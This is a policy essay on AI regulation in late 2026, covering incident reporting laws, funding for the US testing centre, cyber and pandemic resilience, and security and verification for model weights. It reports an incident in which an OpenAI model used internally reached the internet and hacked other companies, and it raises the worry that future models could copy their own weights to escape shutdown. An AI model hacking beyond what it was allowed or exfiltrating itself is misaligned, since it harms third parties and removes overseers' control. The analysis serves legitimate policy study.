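### Incidents and insiders

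Under SB 53, companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

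These duties can still miss important events. In 2026, a model that OpenAI was using internally got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concluded in August that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports within 72 hours and cover incidents linked to internal use.

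Requiring companies to report every incident they find also gives them a reason to look less hard. Aviation regulators address this by being lenient with people who report their own mistakes, but leniency is harder when the mistake might be a crime against another company.

Employees may know about an incident that their company has missed or kept quiet. SB 53 protects them from retaliation for disclosing catastrophic risks, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report illegal acts.

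However, a dangerous act may be legal. Winter and Bullock point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably not have broken any law. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers whether or not anyone had broken the law.

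Of the five measures, whistleblower protection comes closest to being no-regret. It does little harm if decades pass without a takeoff, and it starts working the day it becomes law. Its drawbacks are some frivolous lawsuits and the risk that employees will take trade secrets. But it needs someone in government who can understand what the whistleblower is describing.

### The price of expertise

In the United States, that would ideally be someone at CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The estimate assumes a staff of 184 at $350,000 each, including benefits and support, which comes to about $64 million. Overheads add 10 per cent, bringing the subtotal to $71 million, and contracts and computing power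 add 18 per cent of that, for a total of $84 million.

| Annual funding for the US centre | $ million |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | 10 |
| The same with a federal loan | about 15 |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | 26 |
| President's request for 2027 | 27 |
| Institute for Progress, full version | 84 |
| Same share of government spending as the UK | 850 |

Other estimates are similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests $67–155 million a year for an enlarged centre, plus $155–275 million to set it up with its own high-security computers. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the US centre's present $10 million is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which implies a UK budget of around $80 million. Winter and Bullock put the UK budget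 at roughly ten times the US one.

The $84 million may be too low. The calculation uses the same salary for every employee, but private companies can pay leading researchers many times what a government can. If half of the staff cost twice as much, the total would be about $125 million. The Institute for Progress also assumes that tests can run for many years without major updates, so the staff who build them can move on to other work. Leading benchmarks have often saturated much sooner, though tests for backdoors or help with weapons may last longer than tests of general ability.

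If AI stalls, spending $84 million a year for thirty years would add up to about $2.5 billion. The United States can afford that, but it would still be a real loss.

The release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offers some evidence of what happens when a government lacks enough expertise. According to the Institute for Progress, officials had more than a year's warning that AI was nearing the ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. The White House still had to set up a task force in a hurry when the models came out, and weeks later the agency that defends critical infrastructure did not have access to Mythos. A larger testing centre might have prevented this, although an agency can know exactly what is coming and still fail to get anyone else to prepare.

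Hiring is the hardest part to speed up. UK AISI has made recruiting researchers from leading AI companies one of its performance targets. This helps the government, but if the recruits come from the companies' safety teams, the loss to those teams offsets part of the gain. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency. The corps would cost little in quiet years, but during a takeoff its members would be busiest at their own companies, and they might be advising on whether to restrict their employers.

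Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a centre that began hiring now might also be too late for the earliest takeoffs. In that case, its existing staff would matter more than its planned size.

### A 95 per cent chance of waste

Winter and Bullock argue that a measure can be worth paying for even if it has a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. They say that a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect on such an important invention would justify the cost a thousand times over.

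The arithmetic holds for small programmes. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even if its benefit is 20 times its cost. To break even, a year of the full CAISI budget would have to bring a benefit of $1.68 billion, which is small compared with the economic effects of an industrial revolution. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth $1.68 trillion, and Winter and Bullock give no reason to think that "some positive impact" would be so large.

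The argument also assumes that a failed measure does nothing worse than waste money. If success would be worth $10 billion, a 5 per cent chance of it is worth $500 million. But if there is also a 4.2 per cent chance of an equally large harm, perhaps because officials clear a dangerous model that has passed a faulty test, the expected benefit falls to $80 million, which is less than the $84 million cost.

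The argument also doesn't help a government choose between measures. If a second programme costs the same and has an 8 per cent chance of the same $10 billion benefit, both are easily worth the money, but a government that can run only one loses $300 million in expected value by picking the first. A rich country can usually fund both, but it will find it harder to get another few hundred experts or enough time in Congress.

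Winter and Bullock report that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use the figure to argue that a hasty ban on state AI laws would be hard to reverse, but it also shows that governments have limited political capital. Even a light measure can require a lot of political capital. Utah's HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, cleared a House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

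Winter and Bullock do set one limit by rejecting measures that would significantly slow innovation. Their case for spending $84 million a year is good even without the 95 per cent argument, which would justify almost any other measure against a catastrophe just as well.

### How a definition goes out of date

A reporting rule must define whom it covers. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in summer 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure excludes earlier experiments and R1's later reasoning training, but even if those had cost ten times as much, the total would have been well below the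 threshold. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

SB 53 relies on computing power and company size instead. Its fullest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (CalMatters, 2025). This exempts start-ups from those duties, but in the late and fast future it would also exempt the small team that finds a better method before it has much to sell. That team would still have to file a basic report if it used enough computing power, but it might not need that much.

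Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition as the technology changes. This would sacrifice some accountability, because unelected officials would decide which companies the law covers. Small companies would also lose the assurance that a fixed number gives them. Early versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups. The US Supreme Court has also limited how much power Congress can give agencies.

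They would deal with this by limiting the agency's authority and keeping it answerable to elected politicians. For example, a legislature could let an agency move a threshold but not add new duties. California's SB 53 is more cautious: a state department may recommend changes to who is covered, but only the legislature can make them. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but it also allows the delay that made SB 1047's threshold a problem.

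### Will governments misuse the powers or neglect them?

People who distrust regulators worry that a government given new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that they cannot rule this out, but reply that reports, tests and new staff do not themselves allow a government to ban or seize anything, and that an ignorant government is more likely to overreact in a crisis. Bullock (2026) adds that companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded action. The reply is convincing for whistleblower protection but weaker for flexible definitions, because an agency that decides whom a law covers can extend its own reach.

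Recent events in the United States suggest that neglect and political control are more immediate dangers. CAISI's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI, was led by an acting director and had published no recent research, according to the Associated Press. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

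A testing body is of little use to the public if it keeps its findings secret, and could be worse than none if it changes them to suit a president or a company. These risks matter even if being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money, as some people think. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but might not make it independent. Testing by UK AISI and private groups is a useful backup because no single government can silence all of them.

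### Leaks, and the case for binding limits

Disclosure can also help competitors. Winter and Bullock would have companies publish only what is safe and send sensitive details to a federal agency, since most state governments lack the means to protect them. The Institute for Progress thinks the risk is manageable for industry-wide technical measurements, which the leading American and Chinese companies probably know already. The institute would keep some recent breakthroughs out of public reports. Rivals who know how close they are to each other may also take more risks, though this worry depends on contested models of AI races.

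Under SB 53, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the state understood a report or acted on it.

People who want binding limits now think all this is much too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, and quotes Newsom saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Winter and Bullock reply that stricter measures have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want them should support the lighter ones for now.

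That advice is sound only if a light law doesn't block a stronger one. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so a modest federal standard could have become the maximum. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

The political judgement is also dated. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock gave a moratorium on building data centres as an example of a policy with no realistic prospect of adoption. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Local restrictions are much narrower than a national moratorium, but strict measures no longer look as unlikely as they did in the spring.

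For someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2027, the deeper problem is that information protects people only if an official has the power to act on it. This is why expertise, though strictly no-regret in the invented table, still left a regret of 50 points in the soon and fast future.

### The law in December 2026

The three American state laws on advanced models all require developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to a KPMG comparison. The EU asks for more detail. Under its code of practice for the AI Act, companies write a report on how each model complies with their safety framework and, in some cases, send it to the European AI Office.

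| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in mid-2026, with annual independent audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply; fines possible from August 2026 under the original timetable |
| US FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision |
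| US AI Incident Reporting Act and AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed |

California went further in September, passing two laws on who may audit AI systems, though neither requires developers to have an audit. Even light rules like these can have long lead times. Auditors were originally required to register by January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but Newsom soon ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

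*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress still had no comprehensive AI law at the start of December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a Republican president can veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These requirements would give governments some of the evidence they now lack about automated AI research.

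Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws has made AI safer. California will not start publishing anonymised incident summaries until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says the state still needs better evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

The effect of the laws will be difficult to measure because they cover too few companies for a trial like the one in Michigan, and most of those companies were publishing safety policies before they had to. A better test is whether officials learn anything from the reports that they could not have read in the news, and whether they then act on it. OpenAI's hacking incident is not evidence that the laws work, because it became public without either state law requiring its disclosure.

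## Checking defences against cyberattack and pandemics

A government tester may find that an AI model can break into hospital networks, but patients are no safer until someone repairs the networks. Writers on AI call such work building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The main proposals are to patch critical software, rewrite it in safer programming languages, screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect new diseases early, and stockpile masks and medicines. These would be useful even without advanced AI, because criminals already attack hospitals and new diseases already appear.

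### Why both sides want resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff, but their policy advice centres on resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they point out that attackers, unlike firms, can use a new AI ability without first reorganising. They also doubt that governments can confine powerful models to a few trusted companies, arguing that the methods for building such models are already widely known and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. If dangerous models will spread anyway, it makes sense to prepare potential targets for attacks.

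People who take a fast takeoff seriously recommend the same measures, but argue for them differently. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress in August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out how the United States could prepare for automated AI research. They included only recommendations that would have low costs, or clear benefits, even if the feared risks proved unlikely. They argue that the better a society can absorb shocks from AI, the further development can go before anyone has to slow it down. Many defences also take a long time to put in place.

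The two sides do not agree on every proposed measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts early-warning systems and help for defenders who adopt AI among its no-regret policies. It treats open model releases and competition between developers separately, because they would help with ordinary AI but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It advises pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

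### What each defence costs

Fist and colleagues put a price on only one of the five measures.

| Measure | Cost given | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch critical software | None | Three-year national programme |
| Rewrite it in a safer language | None | Until about 2030 |
| Screen DNA orders | None; suppliers and customers would bear much of it | Depends on Congress |
| Detect pathogens early | $80 million a year | Builds on existing networks |
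| Stockpile masks and medicines | None | Must be finished before an outbreak |

The patching programme, Operation Patchlight, would use advanced AI to find and fix flaws in open-source code, which much critical infrastructure depends on. It would also give that infrastructure's defenders free computing power and AI security tools. Two smaller schemes of this kind, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, are already running.

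Older languages such as C let a program read or overwrite memory it should never touch, and attackers exploit these errors. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. A proposal called the Great Refactor would have AI translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, and Fist and colleagues expect it to save billions of dollars in security costs. Those savings would not depend on a takeoff. However, Rust doesn't protect against weak passwords or faulty logic, and a bad translation can introduce new errors.

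CAISI (2026) provides some evidence on how well AI translates software. It asked models to port small programs from one programming language to another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 78 per cent, against 60 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months earlier. Progress is fast, but people would still have a lot to check if a model with a score of 78 per cent translated the software that runs a power station.

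DNA screening would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and look for dangerous sequences in their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor like it because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and governments can make those harder to obtain wherever the knowledge came from. The measure is easy to reverse and burdens researchers only slightly if the checks are quick, but a buyer refused by one company can try another in a country without screening.

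The $80 million a year would add a kind of genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and hospital patients. The method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a disease that nobody was looking for. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected twelve days sooner will be one-eighth of the size.

Thirty years of the detection system would cost $2.4 billion, an average of $80 million a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that a severe pandemic would cost the country $1 trillion and has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year. The expected loss is then $20 billion a year, and the system pays for itself if it prevents 0.4 per cent of that loss. It could easily do so even if nobody ever uses AI to design a disease, provided that officials act on the alarm. The Michigan insulation trial is a reason to check the claimed detection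 speed in a pilot before relying on it.

Stockpiles are harder to justify in quiet decades because the goods expire. If a store of masks costs $100 million and lasts five years, maintaining it for thirty years costs $600 million (these figures are also invented). Hospitals can reduce the waste by using the oldest masks day to day while the government replaces them. Fist and colleagues also propose paying manufacturers to keep some capacity ready for emergencies, which is an ongoing cost that yields little until a pandemic comes.

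### How strong is the evidence of need?

It is not clear that AI would help a novice make a biological weapon. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with mid-2025 AI models and some without. Fist and colleagues report that the measured effect was not significant.

A trial of that size can miss a large effect if the work is hard. If four of 76 people succeeded without AI and eight of 77 succeeded with it, the success rate would have roughly doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The models tested are also out of date. Fist and colleagues note that newer ones have improved on every biology benchmark, including those that test practical laboratory troubleshooting. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found models outscoring PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on some open-ended questions in biology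 and chemistry. High scores are weaker evidence than a trial, because someone with excellent advice may still contaminate the cell culture. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

The evidence on cyberattack is much stronger. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. Fist and colleagues now put the doubling time for cyber capabilities at around five months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute therefore believes the gains are not limited to one family of models.

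One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. The simulated networks have no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply best to organisations with nobody watching the network, which probably include many schools and small hospitals.

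### How long defenders have

A company that keeps its model closed runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse and cut off users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can never recall it. The strongest models have been closed, and open-weight models of similar ability have followed some months later. That lag gives defenders time to prepare, if they can use the closed model in the meantime.

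Fist and colleagues put the lag at about eight months. Counting from Mythos Preview in April, they concluded that Chinese organisations would have a similar model by the end of 2026, leaving the United States about four months to prepare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. By that measure, the preparation time was already over when Fist and colleagues wrote.

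Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. CAISI also found that Chinese models lag American ones by 8 months when it evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks that included some non-public tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it resembled GPT-5, released eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, close to the ratio of 8 months to 4.

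Epoch's estimate is also imprecise for any single model. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April, with an error range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released six weeks earlier.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives the most useful estimate of this lag for cyber defence. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost 7 months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025. It warns that the new figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April.

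Kimi K3, released in July, illustrates the difficulty. It completed a simulated network attack and had nearly caught up with the best closed models on that kind of attack. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it could not take full control in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best closed models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average.

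A defence that works if the lag is 8 months can fail if it is 4. Suppose defenders get access to a closed model one month after its release, spend two months finding and repairing the flaws it exposes, and need three more to get the repairs installed. They finish after six months, which is two months early for the longer lag and two months late for the shorter one. A school district that takes a year to install updates is late in both cases. Defenders should plan for the shorter lag, since finishing early does them little harm. The lag may even be less than 4 months, because a thief who copied a closed model would end it at once.

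Attacks may also become cheaper once an open-weight model catches up. UK AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. The same low prices help small hospitals that want to test their own systems.

### Can resilience replace restrictions?

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in public about whether defences are enough. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their account of AI as a normal technology and agreed that it fitted the economic evidence so far. He doubted that it fitted the risks, because models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor quote his description of a view of AI that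 "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market, and they take him to endorse that view.

They reply that such regulations would cost a great deal and gain a few months at most. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. To keep dangerous models out of circulation, a government might have to license developers, ban open-weight releases and control what researchers publish. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective, and the damage would be greater in a country that had neglected its defences.

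Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download one. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

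The precedent of fuzzing is encouraging for software, but limited. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, a skilled person usually has to turn it into an attack, whereas the models in UK AISI's simulations did both. Biology has no close equivalent, because people's immune systems can't be updated as quickly as software can be patched.

The short lag doesn't settle the argument in favour of resilience alone either. Four extra months would give an engineer enough time to distribute a patch that takes three, but would make little difference to a programme that will finish rewriting software in 2030. Restrictions therefore work well with quick defences. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they regard testing before release as a relatively mild intervention.

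The remaining dispute, over stronger measures such as licences and bans on open-weight models, depends a good deal on whether governments will build the defences. A president can restrict a company by decree, but resilience needs money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of separate organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has a poor record at this, and they want to improve ordinary policymaking instead of bypassing it. That is a good aim for a slow takeoff, but someone defending restrictions in 2027 only has to show that restrictions are better than the defences a government is likely to have by then.

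Fist and colleagues think that if important software had been secure at the start of 2026, the US government might not have responded to the release of Claude Fable by restricting its deployment.

### If takeoff takes months

Some cyber defences can speed up along with AI, since a model that finds flaws faster can also write repairs faster. Installing the repairs is slower. A hospital, for example, has to test an update before putting it on a life-support machine, and it may have to replace equipment that no longer receives updates. If takeoff came soon and moved fast, a government could still protect the most widely used software and disconnect some of the systems it could not repair.

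Pandemic defences are in a worse position. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers are held back most by missing knowledge and practical skill, while defenders depend more on factories and physical infrastructure. AI removes the attackers' obstacle faster than the defenders'. The COVID-19 vaccine took 9 months to develop, which *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, describes as more than ten times faster than normal. At that pace, a government that ordered a vaccine at the start of a six-month takeoff would not have it before the takeoff ended. Stockpiled masks and air-cleaning equipment already installed in buildings would work from the first day.

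Defences give the most value for money if takeoff is soon and slow, because there is time to finish the slow projects and a long time to use them. If takeoff is late and fast, rewritten software and air-cleaning systems will help only if someone has maintained them for decades. If it is late and slow, or AI stalls, the benefits have to come from protection against ordinary hackers and natural outbreaks. Defences scored −10 points in the late and slow future in the invented regret table. A programme made up mainly of disease detection and patching could probably do better, but one made up of large stockpiles might not.

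### How defences can do harm

Attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, so the repair protects those who install it promptly but may leave those who delay in more danger than before. AI makes this worse by finding flaws faster than organisations can deal with them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in late October, which people were calling "Black October". The people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, which he reads as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but spending more on finding flaws would have done little good that month without more people to repair systems.

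The programme could also leave some flaws unfixed on purpose. Fist and colleagues want the National Security Agency to help lead cyber defence, but the agency also spies on foreign networks, so it has a reason to keep a few useful flaws secret. A civilian body with a duty to report every flaw to the software's maintainers would reduce this risk.

Early access to closed models favours large technology companies and banks, which have the staff to use it, while a rural water company may not know that it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to extend AI-assisted testing and rewards for finding flaws to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. Repairing shared open-source code also helps, because small organisations benefit without asking for access, as long as they install the updates.

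Most of these defences do little to intensify the AI race. If China copies an American system for detecting diseases, both countries are safer. RAND lists managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between nations, and competition is most welcome in that one. The exception is a defence programme that pays companies to build models better at hacking, since those models may leak or encourage rivals to build their own.

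Protection can also lead people to take more risks. In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White argued that American levees, the banks that keep rivers off low-lying land, were encouraging people to build on flood plains. Researchers now call this the levee effect. Suppose a plain has 100 houses and a flood destroys them all once every 20 years on average, for an average loss of five houses a year. A levee that reduces floods to one every 100 years cuts the loss to one house a year. If the apparent safety then attracts another 500 houses, the expected loss rises to six houses a year, and a single flood does six times the damage. The new residents also gain somewhere to live, so the levee may still be worthwhile, but its benefit is much smaller than engineers would expect if they counted only the original houses.

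The comparison with building on a flood plain holds only in part. People don't expose themselves to a pandemic because the government has bought masks, and few know which software has been rewritten in Rust. A hospital that trusts its new defences might connect more equipment to the internet, which is closer to building on the plain. The people most likely to take more risk are those who decide when to release a model or slow its development, because they know what the defences are. If officials let development go far enough to use up the whole safety margin, society may be no safer than before, and it will be in more danger if the defences are weaker than they believe. They could limit the problem by testing the defences under realistic attack before relying on them to relax any rule.

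## Checking model security and the means to verify an agreement

Officials who find that their country's defences are too weak may want AI companies to slow down until the defences improve. A company far ahead of its rivals can slow down and still lead, but it could quickly lose that lead if someone stole its best model. Better security for model weights, the files of numbers that hold what a trained model has learned, would make theft harder. If companies or countries agree to slow down together, each needs to know whether the others are complying. Verification, meaning ways to check what other people's computers are doing, would make an agreement easier to trust.

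### What a thief gains

Training a leading model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating 750 words cost less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without safeguards or monitoring.

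Fist and colleagues think that tighter export controls and other measures could extend America's lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. The theft of a single model could end even the longer lead, and the leading company could then no longer pause without falling behind. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to develop a successor.

Good security may also keep a model from escaping on its own. When OpenAI's models hacked into other companies in July, they were still running on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could shut them off once it found out. Fist and colleagues worry that a future model might copy its own weights to rented computers and act for weeks or months before anyone could stop it.

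### Security levels 4 and 5

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. They defined five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

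| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Isolated, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | On a network cut off from the outside world, except for models in use |
| Visitors | Guards, a log of every visit, no personal devices nearby | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Suppliers | Audited hardware and pre-approved software | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
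| Urgent repairs | Security team can refuse risky shortcuts | No outside devices, even to fix a critical fault |
| Independent layers of defence | 4 | 8 |

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights take up far more data than text does. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and its data centre can send out only one megabyte a second. Even using the whole connection, a thief would need 23 days to copy the model, yet it could carry well over 100,000 words a second to customers. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

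The experts disagreed even more about the top levels as a whole. Some believed level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Level 5 is therefore a target that does not guarantee security.

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet attainable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that a purpose-built centre could reach it with proven technology. Fist and colleagues report RAND's cost estimates as $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a centre at enterprise scale. The larger centre would cost as much as three or four years of the full CAISI budget. The industry could afford this, since it plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in data centres.

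However, this design protects only finished models. Its software is fixed, and few people and little data can go in or out. Automated AI research would involve constantly changing software and training new models, so the centre would not protect the place where a takeoff is most likely to begin. RAND is also judging its own design, which nobody has yet tested against an attack by a determined state.

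Lead time is a bigger problem than money. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. In *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart described a task force that hoped to give American companies the option of level 5 within three years, by spring 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, automated AI research will probably arrive before level 5 security unless something changes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level faster.

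Some of the work can start cheaply now. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy research group IAPS, points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built, and that some cannot be added later. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a reference design for AI data centres, which a law firm explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. A company that follows such a design keeps the option of level 5 open, much as the Thames planners keep options open by reserving land.

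Ordinary security improvements are close to no-regret, since companies have secrets to protect even if AI progress stalls. Level 4 already requires large sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and level 5 requires more. A company that adopted level 5 across all its research would risk the outcome Clark described, in which miserable staff abandon the rules after a few uneventful years. One government pilot would limit these sacrifices and still teach people how to build the next centre.

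Even if a model's weights are perfectly secure, rivals can catch up in other ways. An engineer cannot memorise terabytes of weights but can remember how a model is put together. In a separate study, RAND identified 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, the ideas that improve models or make them cheaper to train. Rivals can also train models on a leading model's answers to customers.

### When security hides too much

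Security rules that keep out spies also keep out other people. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. With so few people able to see what a model is doing, fewer might report a danger, and whistleblower protection is less useful. Outside testers would need special permission to get access. The few people who controlled a model far ahead of anything on sale would also have a great deal of power, whether they worked for a company or the state.

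RAND expected that reaching level 5 would probably require help from the national security community, which could give intelligence agencies a say in how the company runs. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the US government to tighten its control over advanced AI in any case. He wants to divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. For a secure data centre, this could mean a short list of inspectors who report to both Congress and the president.

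Security also makes verification harder. A rival government can't tell from outside a sealed building whether the company inside has slowed down. Monitoring equipment might reassure the rival, but it could also give attackers, or the models themselves, another way to breach the defences. Fist and colleagues therefore want two pilot centres, one designed for security and the other for verification.

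### Three ways to check on a data centre

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 that banned most nuclear tests, and an American research project called Vela developed ways to detect violations. An agreement on AI would need similar methods for computing. Fist and colleagues describe several, none of them mature.

Chip attestation, as Anthropic explains, lets the protected part of a chip produce a signed proof that the chip is running the expected code and that nobody has tampered with it. A country could use this to show that its chips were running only a program both sides had approved. Commercial chips already offer a basic version, but an owner with a good laboratory and plenty of time might be able to forge the signature. Attestation also identifies the program without revealing what people use it for.

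Another method is for the data centre to record its computations and for a trusted system to re-run a small random sample to see whether the results match. Fist and colleagues compare this to a tax audit, which deters cheating without anyone checking every receipt. If 1 per cent of the recorded jobs are false, 300 random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the probability falls to 26 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 3,000 checks. The method misses any work the operator leaves out of the record.

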